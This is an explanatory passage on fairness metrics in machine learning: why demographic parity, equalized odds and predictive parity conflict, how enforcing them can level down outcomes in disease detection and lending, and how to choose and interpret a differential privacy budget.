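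None of these definitions guarantees a good decision. Selecting people by coin flip gives everyone a 50% chance, regardless of their group or suitability, so it satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and individual fairness. It fails predictive parity if base rates differ between groups, because its precision in each group equals that group's base rate.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 50% in group a and 20% in group b. A classifier has a precision and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups.

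In group a, 500 people are truly positive and the classifier finds 400 of them. Those 400 must make up 80% of everyone it selects, so it selects 500 people, 100 of them wrongly. In group b, it finds 160 of the 200 positives and selects 200 people, 40 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 20% in group a (100 of 500 truly negative people) and 5% in group b (40 of 800), and the selection rates are 50% and 20%. Because these rates differ between the groups, the classifier violates both equalized odds and demographic parity, although it satisfies predictive parity.

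In the table, group a stays the same and the decisions in group b change to match it in different ways. The last column shows the best case for equal selection rates, in which the classifier finds every positive in group b.

| | Group a | Group b, same precision and true positive rate | Group b, same true and false positive rates | Group b, same selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 500 | 200 | 320 | 500 |
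| True positives | 400 | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 | 160 | 300 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Chouldechova gives the general relationship, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

If precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, each group's false positive rate is proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Under those conditions, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high as for White defendants. Journalists had found it to be nearly twice as high. Much of that gap therefore follows from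 the base rates once the tool satisfies predictive parity. This does not show that COMPAS was fair, since the base rates come from records that may reflect unequal policing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They require calibration within each group, an average score x for truly positive people that is the same in both groups, and an average score z for truly negative people that is also the same in both. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × z, or z = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). With base rates of 50% and 20%, z must equal both 1 − x and a quarter of 1 − x, which is possible only with perfect prediction (x = 1 and z = 0).

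The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. A yes-or-no classifier can also satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds if it makes no false positives and misses the same share of positives in each group. Perfect prediction still violates demographic parity when base rates differ, because a perfect classifier selects each group at its base rate.

Scores and the decisions based on them can also satisfy different fairness requirements. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* cites a 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who give conditions under which decisions based on a calibrated score can have equal error rates.

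Chouldechova's equation holds under the conditions that *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes, so such decisions still differ in precision between groups when base rates differ.

Fairness metrics conflict less when they only have to be met approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, which still allows some difference in base rates and some prediction error. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable in some settings. Their calculations and tests on five real datasets show that allowing a small gap often leaves many usable models, even when base rates differ moderately.

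For example, suppose the base rate in group b is 40% instead of 20%. A classifier that selects 416 people from that group, 320 of them correctly, has a true positive rate of 80%, a precision of 77% and a false positive rate of 16%. All three are within 5 percentage points of the figures for group a.

Bell and colleagues also find that fairness on several metrics can be easier to reach when the system selects fewer people. One reason to be careful with this result is that a small difference between groups can still be a large ratio. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, a classifier that finds only a fifth of the positives in each group, still with a precision of 0.8, has false positive rates of 5% and 1.25%. The gap is under 4 points, but an unsuitable person in group a is four times as likely to be selected as one in group b. Whoever sets a tolerance should say whether it applies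 to the difference or to the ratio.

Adding more metrics does not remove the need to choose among them. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ, a system that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria violates some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. The theorem counts every difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, so the violated criterion may be one that nobody has reason to care about. The result is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but it only weakly supports calling every system unfair.

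### State why the groups differ

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) offer a framework for deciding when demographic parity is appropriate. They follow a person's characteristics through four "spaces", from innate potential to the final decision, and ask where differences between groups arise. Weerts and colleagues add a fifth space for the decision's effect on the person.

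| Space | What it contains | Hiring example | What can distort the step to the next space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | What a person could become | Potential to be good at sales | Life's bias, such as unequal schooling |
| Construct | What the person is like now | Actual skill at sales | Measurement bias, such as prejudiced appraisals |
| Observed | The recorded data | Work history and appraisal scores | Technical bias, such as a model that is less accurate for one group |
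| Decision | The model's output | Who gets an interview | Unequal utility, such as an interview mattering more to unemployed people |
| Utility | The benefit or harm to the person | What the interview is worth to the applicant | |

Both papers borrow a lending example from the philosopher Reuben Binns. Suppose a bank's records show that women repay late more often than men. This could be measurement bias, where clerks gave men more leeway with deadlines, so equally reliable men and women ended up with different records. It could also be life's bias, where women really do find it harder to repay, perhaps because more of them are single parents with unpredictable expenses. The records would look the same in both cases, so the bank needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right, such as how its clerks applied the deadlines.

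People also disagree about whether all of life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's own choices and reject those that result from luck. The philosopher John Rawls accepted some inequalities from natural talent, provided that social class doesn't shape them and the worst-off benefit. Others think it is never unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives some groups an advantage. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether a difference needs correcting.

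Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the rule that demographic parity is right if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made them look different.

In one example, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, and more of their children develop a severe disorder before birth. A treatment cures the disorder but causes regular migraines. If a perfect test identifies the affected pregnancies, the disadvantaged group gets more treatment, which violates demographic parity. Yet any change to equalise treatment would either deny the cure to a child who needs it or give migraines to a healthy child. Demographic parity is therefore the wrong metric here, even though the groups have equal potential and the cause of the disparity is unjust.

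In the other example, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mainly in a crowded city and the other in thinly populated suburbs. Sending the drones where they save the most people makes city residents ten times as likely to survive as suburban residents. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, even if no injustice led people to live where they do. They admit that this example is less conclusive, and that a good policy would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

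The utility space helps explain the first counterexample. Treatment benefits only people with the disorder, so equal treatment rates do not mean equal benefit. The case for equal rates is stronger for rescue, which benefits everyone.

### Pick the metric that the assumptions support

Weerts and colleagues use the extended framework to work out when demographic parity or equalized odds could be justified. The table below applies their reasoning to the three cases.

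| Case | Assumptions | Metric they support |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Equal potential; unjust circumstances left one group with weaker qualifications | Demographic parity |
| Hiring | Equal true ability; appraisals understate one group's performance | Demographic parity |
| Lending | Accurate records; unjust circumstances raise one group's default rate | Possibly equalized odds |
| Lending | Equal true ability to repay; clerks recorded one group's late payments more strictly | Demographic parity |
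| Disease detection | Accurate diagnoses; unjust circumstances made one group sicker | Possibly equalized odds, but not demographic parity |
| Disease detection | Accurate diagnoses and equal base rates; the model is less accurate for one group | Equalized odds |

Demographic parity has an advantage over error rates and precision when the recorded outcomes are biased, because it is calculated without them. Bias in the outcomes makes those other metrics misleading. But demographic parity then rests on the assumption that the groups' true base rates are equal, which can't be checked against the biased records.

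Demographic parity, which requires treating the same share of each group, can harm patients when applied to disease detection. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in group a and 100 of 1,000 in group b will develop the disease. A perfect test would identify exactly those people for treatment. If doctors had to treat 150 people in each group to satisfy demographic parity, they would leave 50 people in group a without the treatment they need and expose 50 healthy people in group b to severe side effects.

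Equalized odds avoids this problem, but it doesn't always mean equal benefit either. A model could make the same number of mistakes in two groups of the same size, with only missed cases in one and only needless treatments in the other. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the total harm to each group would be the same, although the model violates equalized odds. When base rates differ, equalising the error rates can also mean weighting mistakes differently in different groups. Weerts and colleagues think past injustice can justify this in lending, where it might mean a more lenient policy for women.

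Their analysis does not cover predictive parity. Kleinberg and colleagues give the main reason to want calibration, a related metric. If the same score means different things in different groups, a judge or doctor who knows this has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Calibration therefore suits systems that advise a human decision-maker. Predictive parity alone does not account for the people a system turns down. A lender could have a precision of 80% in both groups while approving 80% of the reliable borrowers in one and 20% in the other.

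Individual fairness fits the view that decisions should depend on people's present qualities. To apply it, someone has to decide which people count as similar, but the relevant qualities usually can't be observed. Two applicants with similar CVs may differ in ability if one had to overcome more prejudice to get the same appraisals. Even if present ability could be measured perfectly, decisions based on it would carry over any injustice that affected how it developed.

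These examples are deliberately simple and leave out long-term effects. They also cover only how to choose a metric for judging a system. Forcing a system to satisfy that metric can have other consequences.

### Public opinion, practice and regulation

Because the choice of metric depends partly on moral assumptions, it seems natural to ask the people the decisions affect. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments about loan decisions that compared three definitions of fairness. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) summarises these as treating similar people similarly, never favouring a worse candidate over a better one, and making the chance of approval proportional to the chance of being the best choice. Participants tended to prefer the proportional rule, which Saxena and colleagues call "calibrated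 fairness". When the researchers added information about the applicants' race, the results also gave some support to affirmative action.

All three definitions concern how to treat individuals, so the experiments don't show whether people would prefer demographic parity or equalized odds. The experiments also covered only loans, and people may judge fairness differently in decisions about medical treatment or bail.

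Another difficulty with asking people about group metrics is that they may not understand them. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann et al., 2020) presents a test of how well people understand demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity (which requires only equal true positive rates), and uses it in an online survey to study how understanding relates to opinion. Support can fall as understanding grows, so a company that cites public support for its metric should show that respondents knew what it meant, ideally by giving them worked cases instead of formulas.

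Practitioners also report unclear definitions of fairness and limited support for metrics, according to *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), which draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI projects across 23 countries. Interviewees said their teams often put model performance, deadlines and missing features first. The paper gives the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot tell from this whether to equalise approvals or errors, or how a lender could ignore applicants' finances.

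Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, argue that regulators make the same mistake. They imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether a defendant is dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overstates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. The second has equal error rates across groups but makes slightly more errors for everyone. The third is accurate and even-handed but needs more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that official frameworks do not help the court decide, and write that the EU's AI Act requires privacy, accuracy and protection against bias without setting minimum levels or priorities among them.

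Regulators then criticise particular systems after the fact, which Bambauer and Zarsky call the "abdication/ad-hoc criticism" problem. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, for instance, cited a lender that charged graduates of a historically Black university more to refinance student loans. The underlying study used three fictional borrowers who differed only in the university they had attended. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the higher price is unfair in itself, or only if these graduates default less often than others who pay the same price, a question the *Blueprint* doesn't settle.

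They accept that some systems are badly designed, and think the health programme's use of cost could probably be fixed without making the system less fair in other ways. They are concerned with systems that can improve on one kind of fairness only by getting worse on another. Where the law sets no clear priority, they propose calling such a system "fair enough" if its developers made the trade-offs consciously and with good reasons.

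This would give developers more certainty, but it leaves a moral choice to the party with the most to gain from it. Weerts and colleagues doubt that practitioners have the authority to decide alone what a just distribution is, and ask them at least to be open about their reasoning. A company could also test its system on several metrics, keep the one with the best result and write the justification afterwards. This is harder if the company has to record its label, its assumptions about the groups and its chosen metric before it sees any results.

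## Enforcing a fairness metric without harming those it should protect

A company can use a fairness metric only to check its system, or it can alter the system until the metric reaches an acceptable value. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are "particularly sensitive" to Goodhart's law when used in the second way, as constraints. They do not compare fairness measures with other kinds, so their evidence does not support "particularly". But there is good reason to expect trouble, because most group fairness metrics measure a gap between groups, which can also close if the better-off group does worse. For example, a hospital satisfies demographic parity whether it treats everybody or nobody.

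### Separate and randomised thresholds

Weerts and colleagues focus their argument on a method from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The method changes only how a trained model's scores become decisions, not the model itself. To set it up, a developer needs a sample of people whose scores, groups and true outcomes are known. Developers usually use it to achieve equalized odds.

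1. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. On a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side, these points form the group's ROC curve. The better the model works for a group, the higher its curve.
2. Look for points where the groups' curves meet. Giving each group its own threshold can put them all at such a point.
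3. If the curves meet only at the ends, where the system selects nobody or everybody, or at a point with too many errors, randomise. A group then gets two thresholds. The system accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and flips a (possibly weighted) coin for people in between. This can produce any pair of rates on the straight line between two points on the curve.
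4. Among the pairs of rates that every group can reach, choose the one with the lowest expected cost of errors.

Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, needs no coin flips. One fixed threshold per group is enough.

Even without randomisation, separate thresholds are controversial. If a score is a calibrated probability and correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold is:

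cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a case of a disease is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, a hospital should treat patients whose probability of having the disease is above 1/5, or 0.2. A hospital that uses a threshold of 0.2 for one group and 0.5 for another acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as a needless treatment in the first group, but only equally bad in the second. Critics therefore say that separate thresholds hold people to different standards. In lending, these thresholds may also face legal challenges.

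But separate thresholds can also restore a common standard. If supervisors mark every member of one group down by 10 points, a cut-off of 60 for that group requires the same true performance as a cut-off of 70 for the other. The case for separate thresholds therefore depends on why the groups' scores differ, which the method does not take into account.

### Levelling down in disease detection

The disease-detection model determines who gets a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Suppose its true positive rate is 0.9 and its false positive rate is 0.1 in group A. In group B, where the symptoms are harder to recognise, the rates are 0.7 and 0.3.

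If the hospital replaces a random half of group A's predictions with coin flips, the true positive rate in A becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The false positive rate becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. The system now satisfies equalized odds.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases per 1,000 ill people | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Needless treatments per 1,000 healthy people | 100 | 300 | 300 |

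Nobody in group B gains anything. Equality comes only from making the better-off group worse off, which is called levelling down. This can happen even when the method is used correctly. If ill and healthy people are equally numerous and both kinds of error are equally bad, this is the best rule the method can derive from these yes-or-no predictions. Coin flips can move a group below its own ROC curve but never above it, so equality limits every group to what the model can achieve for the group it serves worst.

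With scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, the coin flips would decide the cases of people whose scores fall between the two thresholds, which are supposed to be the uncertain cases. Weerts and colleagues doubt that this justifies the coin flips. If the model is poorly calibrated, the cases between the thresholds may not be the uncertain ones. The method also doesn't limit how far apart the thresholds are, so in the extreme, everyone in a group could get a random decision.

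Hardt and colleagues present the dependence on the worst-served group as an advantage. Under equalized odds, a decision-maker can no longer do well by predicting accurately only for the majority, so it has a reason to collect better data on everyone else. In the example, improving group B's rates to 0.8 and 0.2 would let the hospital improve group A's to the same level. This argument is reasonable for a lender, who loses money on every error. It is weaker for a hospital, because the extra errors harm patients in group A while they wait for a better model, and the data needed to build one may not exist.

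Levelling down is also easy to overlook, because reports on systems adjusted for fairness often give only the size of the gap between groups, which hides the loss. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that developers usually want equality with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The way to get it is to change the decisions the model is least sure about in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. They ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and each time one group's rate rose while the other's fell. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite an analysis by Zietlow and colleagues in computer vision, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

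### When lowering one group's results might be justified

Some egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself. On that view, the coin flips improve the situation in at least one respect, even though they help nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few philosophers think equality is all that matters, and that most egalitarians also care how well off people are. Those egalitarians can regret the original gap and still reject closing it by missing 200 more cases per 1,000 ill people.

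Equality can also matter for its effects, which depend heavily on context. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court let this stand in 1971. The closure applied to everyone equally, but it signalled to Black residents that the city would rather have no pools than share them. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued Benton County, Oregon, the county also treated everyone equally by suspending all marriage licences until the courts settled the law, but gay and lesbian residents understood this as support.

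A developer could similarly withhold a medical model from all patients until it works well enough for each group. That decision would be deliberate and temporary, and people could see and debate it. An algorithm that quietly worsens one group's predictions doesn't create the same pressure to improve the model.

If an employer can interview only 50 people, turning down a suitable applicant from group A frees a place for someone from group B. This isn't levelling down in the strict sense, because someone gains, and Weerts and colleagues think past injustice against group B could justify it. The argument doesn't apply to the disease model, because missing a case in group A doesn't help any patient in group B.

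### Minimum performance levels

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality constraints with "minimum rate constraints", which require each group to reach at least a stated selection rate, true positive rate or precision. Making a group worse off no longer helps to satisfy the constraint, so there is reason to do it only when helping another group requires it.

They tested the idea on a standard census dataset in which an unconstrained model selects women much less often than men. As they raised the minimum selection rate, the rate for women rose until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. They could also give women the same rate as under ordinary demographic parity without lowering the rate for men, so the losses that ordinary methods impose are sometimes avoidable. However, overall accuracy was usually lower than with an equality constraint that left the same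 gap between women and men. The results also come from the data used to fit the thresholds, so they show how the constraint behaves more than how well it would work on new people.

In the disease example, a minimum true positive rate of 0.8 would require no change for group A. The hospital could reach it in group B by also treating a random third of the people whom the model had cleared. Missed cases would fall from 300 to 200 per 1,000 ill people, but needless treatments would rise from 300 to 533 per 1,000 healthy people. If the model produced risk scores, the hospital could treat the most likely cases instead and reach the minimum with fewer needless treatments, but the constraint would not add any information to the model. Somebody still has to decide how many needless treatments are worth one detected case, and what the minimum should be.

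### Delayed effects in lending

A higher selection rate helps a group only if selection is good for the people selected. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines this by modelling how one round of bank lending changes the average credit score of each of two groups. Each applicant's score corresponds to a chance of repayment. Repaying a loan raises the score, and defaulting lowers it.

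In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher chance to expect a profit. It needs more than 80% if a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, and more than about 91% if a default costs it ten times what it earns. The table below shows this calculation for four borrowers, with profit measured in multiples of the profit on a repaid loan.

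| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit (default costs 4) | Bank's expected profit (default costs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +64 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| 85% | +41 | +0.25 | −0.65 |
| 75% | +19 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| 60% | −15 | −1.00 | −3.40 |

A bank that only maximises profit would refuse the borrower with a 75% chance of repaying, even though a loan would benefit that borrower on average. A fairness constraint can help such people by getting them approved. But if it also leads the bank to approve many people with a 60% chance, the group's average score can end up lower than with no lending at all. So as the bank lends to more of a group, starting with the highest scores, the group's average score rises to a peak and then falls.

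Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Simple profit maximisation never lowers the average as long as the bank is more cautious than the borrower's interests require, as it is here. Demographic parity is most likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets the common approval rate mainly to suit the larger group. Equal opportunity can instead reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of reliable borrowers in that group than in the other, because it requires the two shares to be equal.

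To see which outcomes were plausible, the researchers used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for Black and White borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity left it about where it would have been with no constraint. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither constraint lowered the average. The bank was then cautious enough to refuse many people who would have benefited from a loan, so a constraint had more room to help.

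The credit data are real, but the consequences are simulated. Liu and colleagues assumed how many points a credit score gains or loses, assumed that a refusal leaves the score unchanged, and followed only one round of lending. An average can also rise while many individuals are worse off. The study is good evidence that equal approval rates can harm the group they are meant to protect, but not that they usually do. It also shows that a constraint is more likely to help when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay and so lends that group too little.

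They suggest instead maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, the outcome of interest, while capping the bank's loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) looks for the most accurate model that also meets stated limits on delayed impact. It adds that some applications may need fairness in the present as well as in the long term. Both approaches depend on accurately forecasting how decisions affect people. A credit score is also a proxy for financial well-being, so optimising it risks raising scores without improving well-being.

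### Causal definitions and avoidable losses

Some researchers have tried to improve fairness metrics by building cause and effect into them. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a university with limited places has to satisfy such definitions. "Counterfactual equalized odds" requires equal admission rates across racial groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. "Counterfactual fairness" requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same if they had belonged to another racial group, including any effect this would have had on things like their schooling and test scores.

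The main theorem covers decision-makers who want more graduates and who value diversity to different degrees, including not at all. For almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of several causal definitions of fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another policy, using no more places, that all of these decision-makers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each constrained policy had an alternative that produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

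An efficient admissions policy could satisfy counterfactual equalized odds only by coincidence. Such a policy has one cut-off per group, because otherwise the university could swap an admitted applicant for a stronger rejected one from the same group. Requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. These cut-offs would also have to produce equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, but the university has no cut-off left to adjust. The paper extends the result to ordinary equalized odds, where it would take the same coincidence for two ROC curves to meet at the best point.

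Counterfactual fairness had an even stranger effect in the simulation, where it forced the university to admit everyone with the same probability. The definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across all the test scores they might have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, this is possible only if every one of those scores gives the same highest chance. If the applicant could have had any score as a member of the other group, everyone must have the same chance. The result does not hold if changing race would shift every score by the same amount, but Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform effect is unlikely.

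These results are strong, but they apply to a limited set of preferences. "Everyone" means every decision-maker who judges policies by graduation and diversity, not every applicant, since some would lose their places under the alternative. The theorem also doesn't cover people who think it is wrong for race to affect admission, whatever the consequences. "Almost every" refers to how often a better policy exists, not to how much better it is. One definition, counterfactual predictive parity, can be compatible with an efficient policy, though not in some common cases. The practical lesson is to calculate how much a constraint would reduce graduation and diversity before adopting it.

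### Language models that should notice differences

A similar problem arises in language models when developers equate fairness with treating every group identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) points out that the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. The US military draft applies only to men, and calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist. A test that penalises every difference between groups would count a correct answer about the draft as bias.

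Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions across eight scenarios. They separated questions of fact, like the one about the draft, from questions of value, like the one about insults, and distinguished both from tests that only measure associations between groups and traits. They found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, so a model that scores well on a test of identical treatment may still lack it. They also found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse on this dimension. A model that has learned to avoid distinctions between groups can lose correct distinctions along with prejudiced ones.

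Scores on the questions of value need more caution than scores on the questions of fact, because they depend partly on judgements built into the benchmark, which a reader may not share. The tested models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. A developer who wants to know whether debiasing has harmed a current model should run both kinds of test on it before and after debiasing.

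### Checks before and after enforcement

Before enforcing a metric, a developer should record the absolute results for each group, such as missed cases per 1,000 ill people, and state the largest decline it will accept in any group's results. It also helps to compare a version of the system that requires equal rates across groups with one that requires only a minimum rate for each group. If the minimum-rate version helps the disadvantaged group as much and harms the other group less, the equality constraint needs further justification. Where the benefit depends on later events, as with loans, the developer should estimate the point at which a positive decision starts to harm the person who receives it.

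After enforcement, the developer should compare each person's old and new decisions, because totals hide some of the changes. For 1,000 ill people in group A of the disease example, the coin flips have this effect on average:

| | Treated after | Not treated after |
|---|---|---|
| Treated before | 675 | 225 |
| Not treated before | 25 | 75 |

Missed cases rise by a net 200, but 225 people lose a treatment they needed and 25 others gain one by chance. A similar table for group B would show no changes, which is the clearest sign of levelling down. If the system randomises, it should record which decisions depended on chance. Otherwise a patient who asks the reason for a decision may get a false explanation.

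Effects over time are easiest to see among people who received a different decision because of the change. A lender that lowers its approval threshold can track the borrowers it would previously have refused and compare them with similar applicants just below the new threshold. Under the gains and losses that Liu and colleagues assumed, the lender should raise the threshold again if fewer than two-thirds of these new borrowers repay, even if doing so widens the gap in approval rates.

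## Choosing and reporting a privacy guarantee

An auditor can recalculate a system's fairness metrics from its decisions and the true outcomes, but a privacy budget has to be derived from how the system adds noise, not from its outputs. The result depends on what the person deriving it decides to count. Two correct calculations for the same system can give 10 and 0.1, so anyone who sets or checks a budget needs to know exactly what the number limits.

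### What epsilon limits

Survey researchers have used a simple form of differential privacy since 1965, decades before it had that name. Suppose a survey asks whether people have taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have taken drugs say "yes" 75% of the time, and people who haven't say it 25% of the time. A single "yes" proves little, but the researchers can still estimate the total. If a share p of people have taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p, so if 40% of people answer "yes", the researchers would estimate that p is about 30%.

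This method is called randomised response. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has taken drugs as from someone who hasn't, and differential privacy puts a limit on ratios of this kind. A randomised algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In the survey, each dataset is one person's answer and δ (delta) is zero. The largest ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε (epsilon) is ln 3, or about 1.1.

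Delta allows for rare outputs that break the limit, so it has to be very small. A system that published each person's full record with probability 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but would expose about 1,000 people out of a million. Developers therefore usually set delta below one divided by the number of people.

The factor e^ε grows quickly as ε increases. The table shows what it permits when δ is zero. The last two columns assume an attacker who wants to know whether a particular person's record is in the data and is initially 50% or 1% sure that it is.

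| Epsilon | Largest permitted factor | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | About 3,000 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 16 | About 8.9 million | Over 99.999% | 99.999% |

These figures are upper limits, not measurements of risk. They must hold for the most revealing output the system could produce, for the most exposed person, and against an attacker who already knows everyone else's data. A typical output may reveal far less. The true limit may also be lower than the reported one, because researchers can only report what they have proved.

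The same epsilon can also mean different things in different systems. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, applies randomised response to a choice among 3,790 emoji. With an epsilon of ln 3, the system would report the wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. To report the right one 75% of the time, as in the two-coin survey, it would need an epsilon of about 9.3. Cyffers infers from this that a fairly large budget can still offer meaningful protection. But at 9.3 the system would reveal the right emoji three times in four, compared with once in 3,790 for a random guess. The example is stronger evidence that epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing the possible outputs than that 9.3 is safe.

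### Repeated releases

When a system releases several results about the same people, the budgets add up, a property called composition. Suppose the survey asks the same question nine times and people flip new coins each time. The total budget is 9 × ln 3, or about 9.9. Each answer is still right only 75% of the time, but the majority of the nine answers is right 95% of the time. More careful accounting can often prove a smaller total, but every new release still adds to it.

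Differential privacy is also robust to post-processing, which means no later calculation on a released result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. This holds even if the attacker has a more powerful computer or another database to compare with the result.

An older standard, k-anonymity, lacks these properties. It requires every record to look the same as at least k − 1 others on identifying details such as age and postcode. Suppose a hospital publishes one table that groups patients by age and another that groups them by postcode, and Anna is in a group of three in each. The diagnoses are flu, diabetes and cancer in her age group, and cancer, asthma and migraine in her postcode group. Each table satisfies k-anonymity with k = 3, but anyone who knows Anna's age and postcode can compare the two and work out that she has cancer. K-anonymity also gives the hospital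 no measure of how much protection patients would lose if it published a second table.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy compares what happens with a person's data to what happens without it, so it doesn't cover harm that would occur either way. If a study finds that people in one district have more car accidents, an insurer can charge a resident more even if that resident was never in the study. The definition also doesn't limit how data is collected or used, so a company could compute, with an epsilon of 0.1, which neighbourhoods have the most problem gamblers and sell the list to casinos.

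The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can be used to judge such uses. She defines privacy as the flow of information in ways appropriate to its social context, and describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared (the "transmission principle"). For example, a family doctor may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral, but sending the same record to the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy. Blocking an appropriate flow can also be a violation, for instance if patients had no way to tell their doctors about their health.

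The theory describes one person's information, which someone either shares or doesn't, so it has trouble with modern uses of data such as a model trained on a million people's records. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) proposes a sixth element, the "transmission property", for technical facts about a flow, such as "randomised response with an epsilon of 1/2". The transmission principle remains a social or legal rule, such as the person's consent.

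Under this proposal, the people choosing epsilon would first use the purpose and norms of the setting to decide which values of epsilon would make the flow of information appropriate. They would then look for the best balance between accuracy and privacy among those values. In the casino example, they might conclude that no value of epsilon would make the flow appropriate.

Benthall and Cummings admit that social expectations about differential privacy have not settled and that many people don't understand how it works. Their framework therefore can't yet supply a value for epsilon. Its main benefit is getting people to ask whether the information should flow at all before they argue about epsilon.

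### Lower numbers without more privacy

Cyffers argues that the privacy budget, epsilon, is an example of Goodhart's law. Once researchers treat a small epsilon as the goal, they can reach it by changing what they count. She compares this to unemployment figures that fell mainly because officials stopped counting some of the unemployed.

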